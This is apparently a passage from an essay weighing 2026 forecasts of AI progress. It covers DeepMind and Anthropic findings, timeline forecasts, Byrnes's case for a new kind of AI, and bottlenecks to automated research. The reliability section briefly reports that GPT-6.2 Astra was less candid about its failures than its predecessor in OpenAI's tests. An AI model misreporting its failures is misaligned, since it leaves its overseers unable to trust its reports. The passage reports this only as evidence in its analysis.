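Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work in October. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts. According to Decrypt's article, the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

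If AI assistance had doubled progress at Anthropic, a rival with similar models might be expected to see at least part of the benefit, though the companies may use agents differently. They also used different indexes and methods of analysis, so their findings could differ even if they were improving at the same rate. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method alone.

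The head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since given AI more credit. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This doesn't necessarily contradict the October report, because AI could help a company release models more often while each release improved by less. The October finding is the better evidence of how fast the company's capabilities had been growing, since Kavukcuoglu was speaking some weeks later and, in that account, gave no measurement.

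### Forecasts of different milestones

METR's assessment quickly changed some forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as the point at which an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

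The group estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in models' research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI handles, and with how much help, gives late 2027. Extending the staff's estimates of their own speed gives mid-2028. The group also has a larger simulation in which AI speeds up its own development. In the runs where AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, the median date was February 2027.

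These methods share much of their evidence, because several depend on Anthropic's data or METR's interpretation of it. Even the simulation's most aggressive version had put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November below 4%. Such a large miss is a reason to doubt both the 1.7 figure and the simulation, which the group nevertheless used again with the same ranges of assumptions. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge the miss and say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about its cause. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, much of the reason for moving the forecast disappears.

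*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports far later dates. In April and May, its panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on the assumption that this will happen this century. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually accurate records of past predictions.

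| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human ones | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 |
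| Experts, spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050 |

Some of the gap between 2027 and 2047 comes from differences between the milestones. AI research has fast experiments and clear scores, and a company can automate it without automating law or teaching. But the milestone in the second row covers at least as much as the one in the third and fourth, so the forecasters do disagree. Some of the disagreement could arise because the panel answered months before METR's report, but that is unlikely to explain two decades.

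Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. In medicine, their argument is more about how soon patients benefit from a treatment than about whether an AI could discover it. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would not refute them if hospitals and regulators took another twenty years to make full use of it.

Cotra's record is a reason for caution about all these dates. In January she forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She abandoned that forecast within weeks, and in March she guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours by December, well above the 27 hours that METR then reported on its new, harder tasks.

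Because the tasks changed, neither forecast can be judged firmly. But a well-informed specialist changed her forecast more than fourfold in two months, and her first number was closer to the next published figure than her revised one. Forecasters have good reason to respond to new evidence, but they can easily overreact to a single result.

### Byrnes's case for a different kind of AI

Steven Byrnes thinks that even the most careful extrapolation of the trend for language models will give the wrong answer. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will never found and run a large company unaided, even with better scaffolds and more training. He expects a new kind of AI to do it, probably within 5 to 25 years, and to need remarkably little computing power.

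Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units with a broadly similar structure, and the plan for the whole brain fits in a small genome. With this one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, although evolution had not prepared them for any of these. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple learning method can produce all such abilities and that nobody has discovered it yet. He argues that language models lack this method and that developers compensate with huge amounts of computing and engineering.

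The brain shows that some system can do these things, and probably that it can do them with much less data than language models use. That doesn't rule out language models reaching the same abilities less efficiently. Byrnes believes language models can't reach them, but he says he won't argue for this in the essay, and he expects events to settle it fairly soon.

A stronger argument for his view is that people keep learning as they work. Byrnes notes that a person can take up an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot and improve within hours. A chemist likewise learns from years of work on one family of compounds. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so an agent has to carry what it has learned as notes in its input. Nobody knows whether notes and occasional retraining can replace years of practice in a field where much of the knowledge is unwritten.

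Evidence since the essay has weakened another of Byrnes's arguments, that language models will help people discover the new kind of AI only as a useful tool, as programming libraries do. Claude's 3SUM algorithm was a new idea that specialists had missed, so a language model might also find a better learning method. Byrnes also cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that could stay unsolved despite fame and a million-dollar prize, and AI has since helped to prove it. The long wait for a proof supports his point that important ideas can go undiscovered for a long time, but AI's role in the proof makes it more likely that AI will discover such ideas.

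If a language model invented such a system, and that system then cured a disease, Byrnes would be right that the breakthrough required a different kind of AI, but people who expected language models to lead to the cure would also be right.

### What could slow growth or speed it up

Growth may slow because a recent source of progress, the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, may run out. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reported that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A developer that spends 1% of its training budget on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold for little extra money, but if the share is already 50%, doubling the spending would use the entire budget. METR's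 figure from November, a doubling every 3.6 months, is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, though the prediction also covers 2027.

Training on longer tasks also costs more. A million attempts like the 19-day, $2,600 run on *MirrorCode* would cost $2.6 billion, and each would take nearly three weeks to produce a score. Developers can reduce the expense by training on shorter pieces or using cheaper models, but then they rely on skill at the pieces carrying over to the whole task. More computing doesn't solve the problem when no program can score the result. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability since 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

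People could also decide to slow down. Chan and Huamani report that Dario Amodei called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Lifland and colleagues assume in their forecast that there will be no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The main reason to expect faster growth is that each generation of models may help build the next. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. However, Cotra notes that new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so AI's help has to keep increasing just to maintain a faster pace.

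The balance between these effects changes the near-term dates only modestly. If doublings keep taking 3.6 months, horizons will reach a work-year in 22 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they will reach it in 17 months, and if each takes 10% more, in 29. The faster case will differ more from the others later, but within the next two years the choice of assumption matters less than whether the trend applies to research at all.

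### Reliability, judgement and biology

Of the abilities that agents lack, reliability seems the most likely to improve with general progress, as it has so far. Honest reporting of failures is less certain to improve, because GPT-6.2 Astra was less candid than its weaker predecessor in two of OpenAI's tests. Developers will probably have to train agents separately to report failures honestly, and can do so only for omissions they know how to detect.

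Judgement is harder to extrapolate. A superhuman AI researcher would need to choose experiments well, so anyone who accepts the forecast for 2027 already expects judgement to improve greatly. But that improvement would be in AI research, where an experiment often takes hours and can be rerun on the same computer the next day. An agent could become excellent at choosing AI experiments and still be ordinary at choosing which protein to target in Alzheimer's disease. Research on how models choose experiments when results are slow and noisy would be better evidence of their ability in medical research than another year of time-horizon measurements on software tasks.

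A larger model may improve understanding of biology by extracting more from existing texts and measurements, as in the virus-shell predictions, although most possible interventions are still untried.

The other way is to do new experiments. If each experiment on liver cells takes three weeks, an agent could get only about 32 results in a row, however capable it became, in the 22 months that horizons would take to grow from 27 hours to a work-year. With a thousand possible causes to test, ten experiments would be enough if the agent could design each one to rule out half of the remaining causes, but 32 experiments that each ruled out one cause would leave 968.
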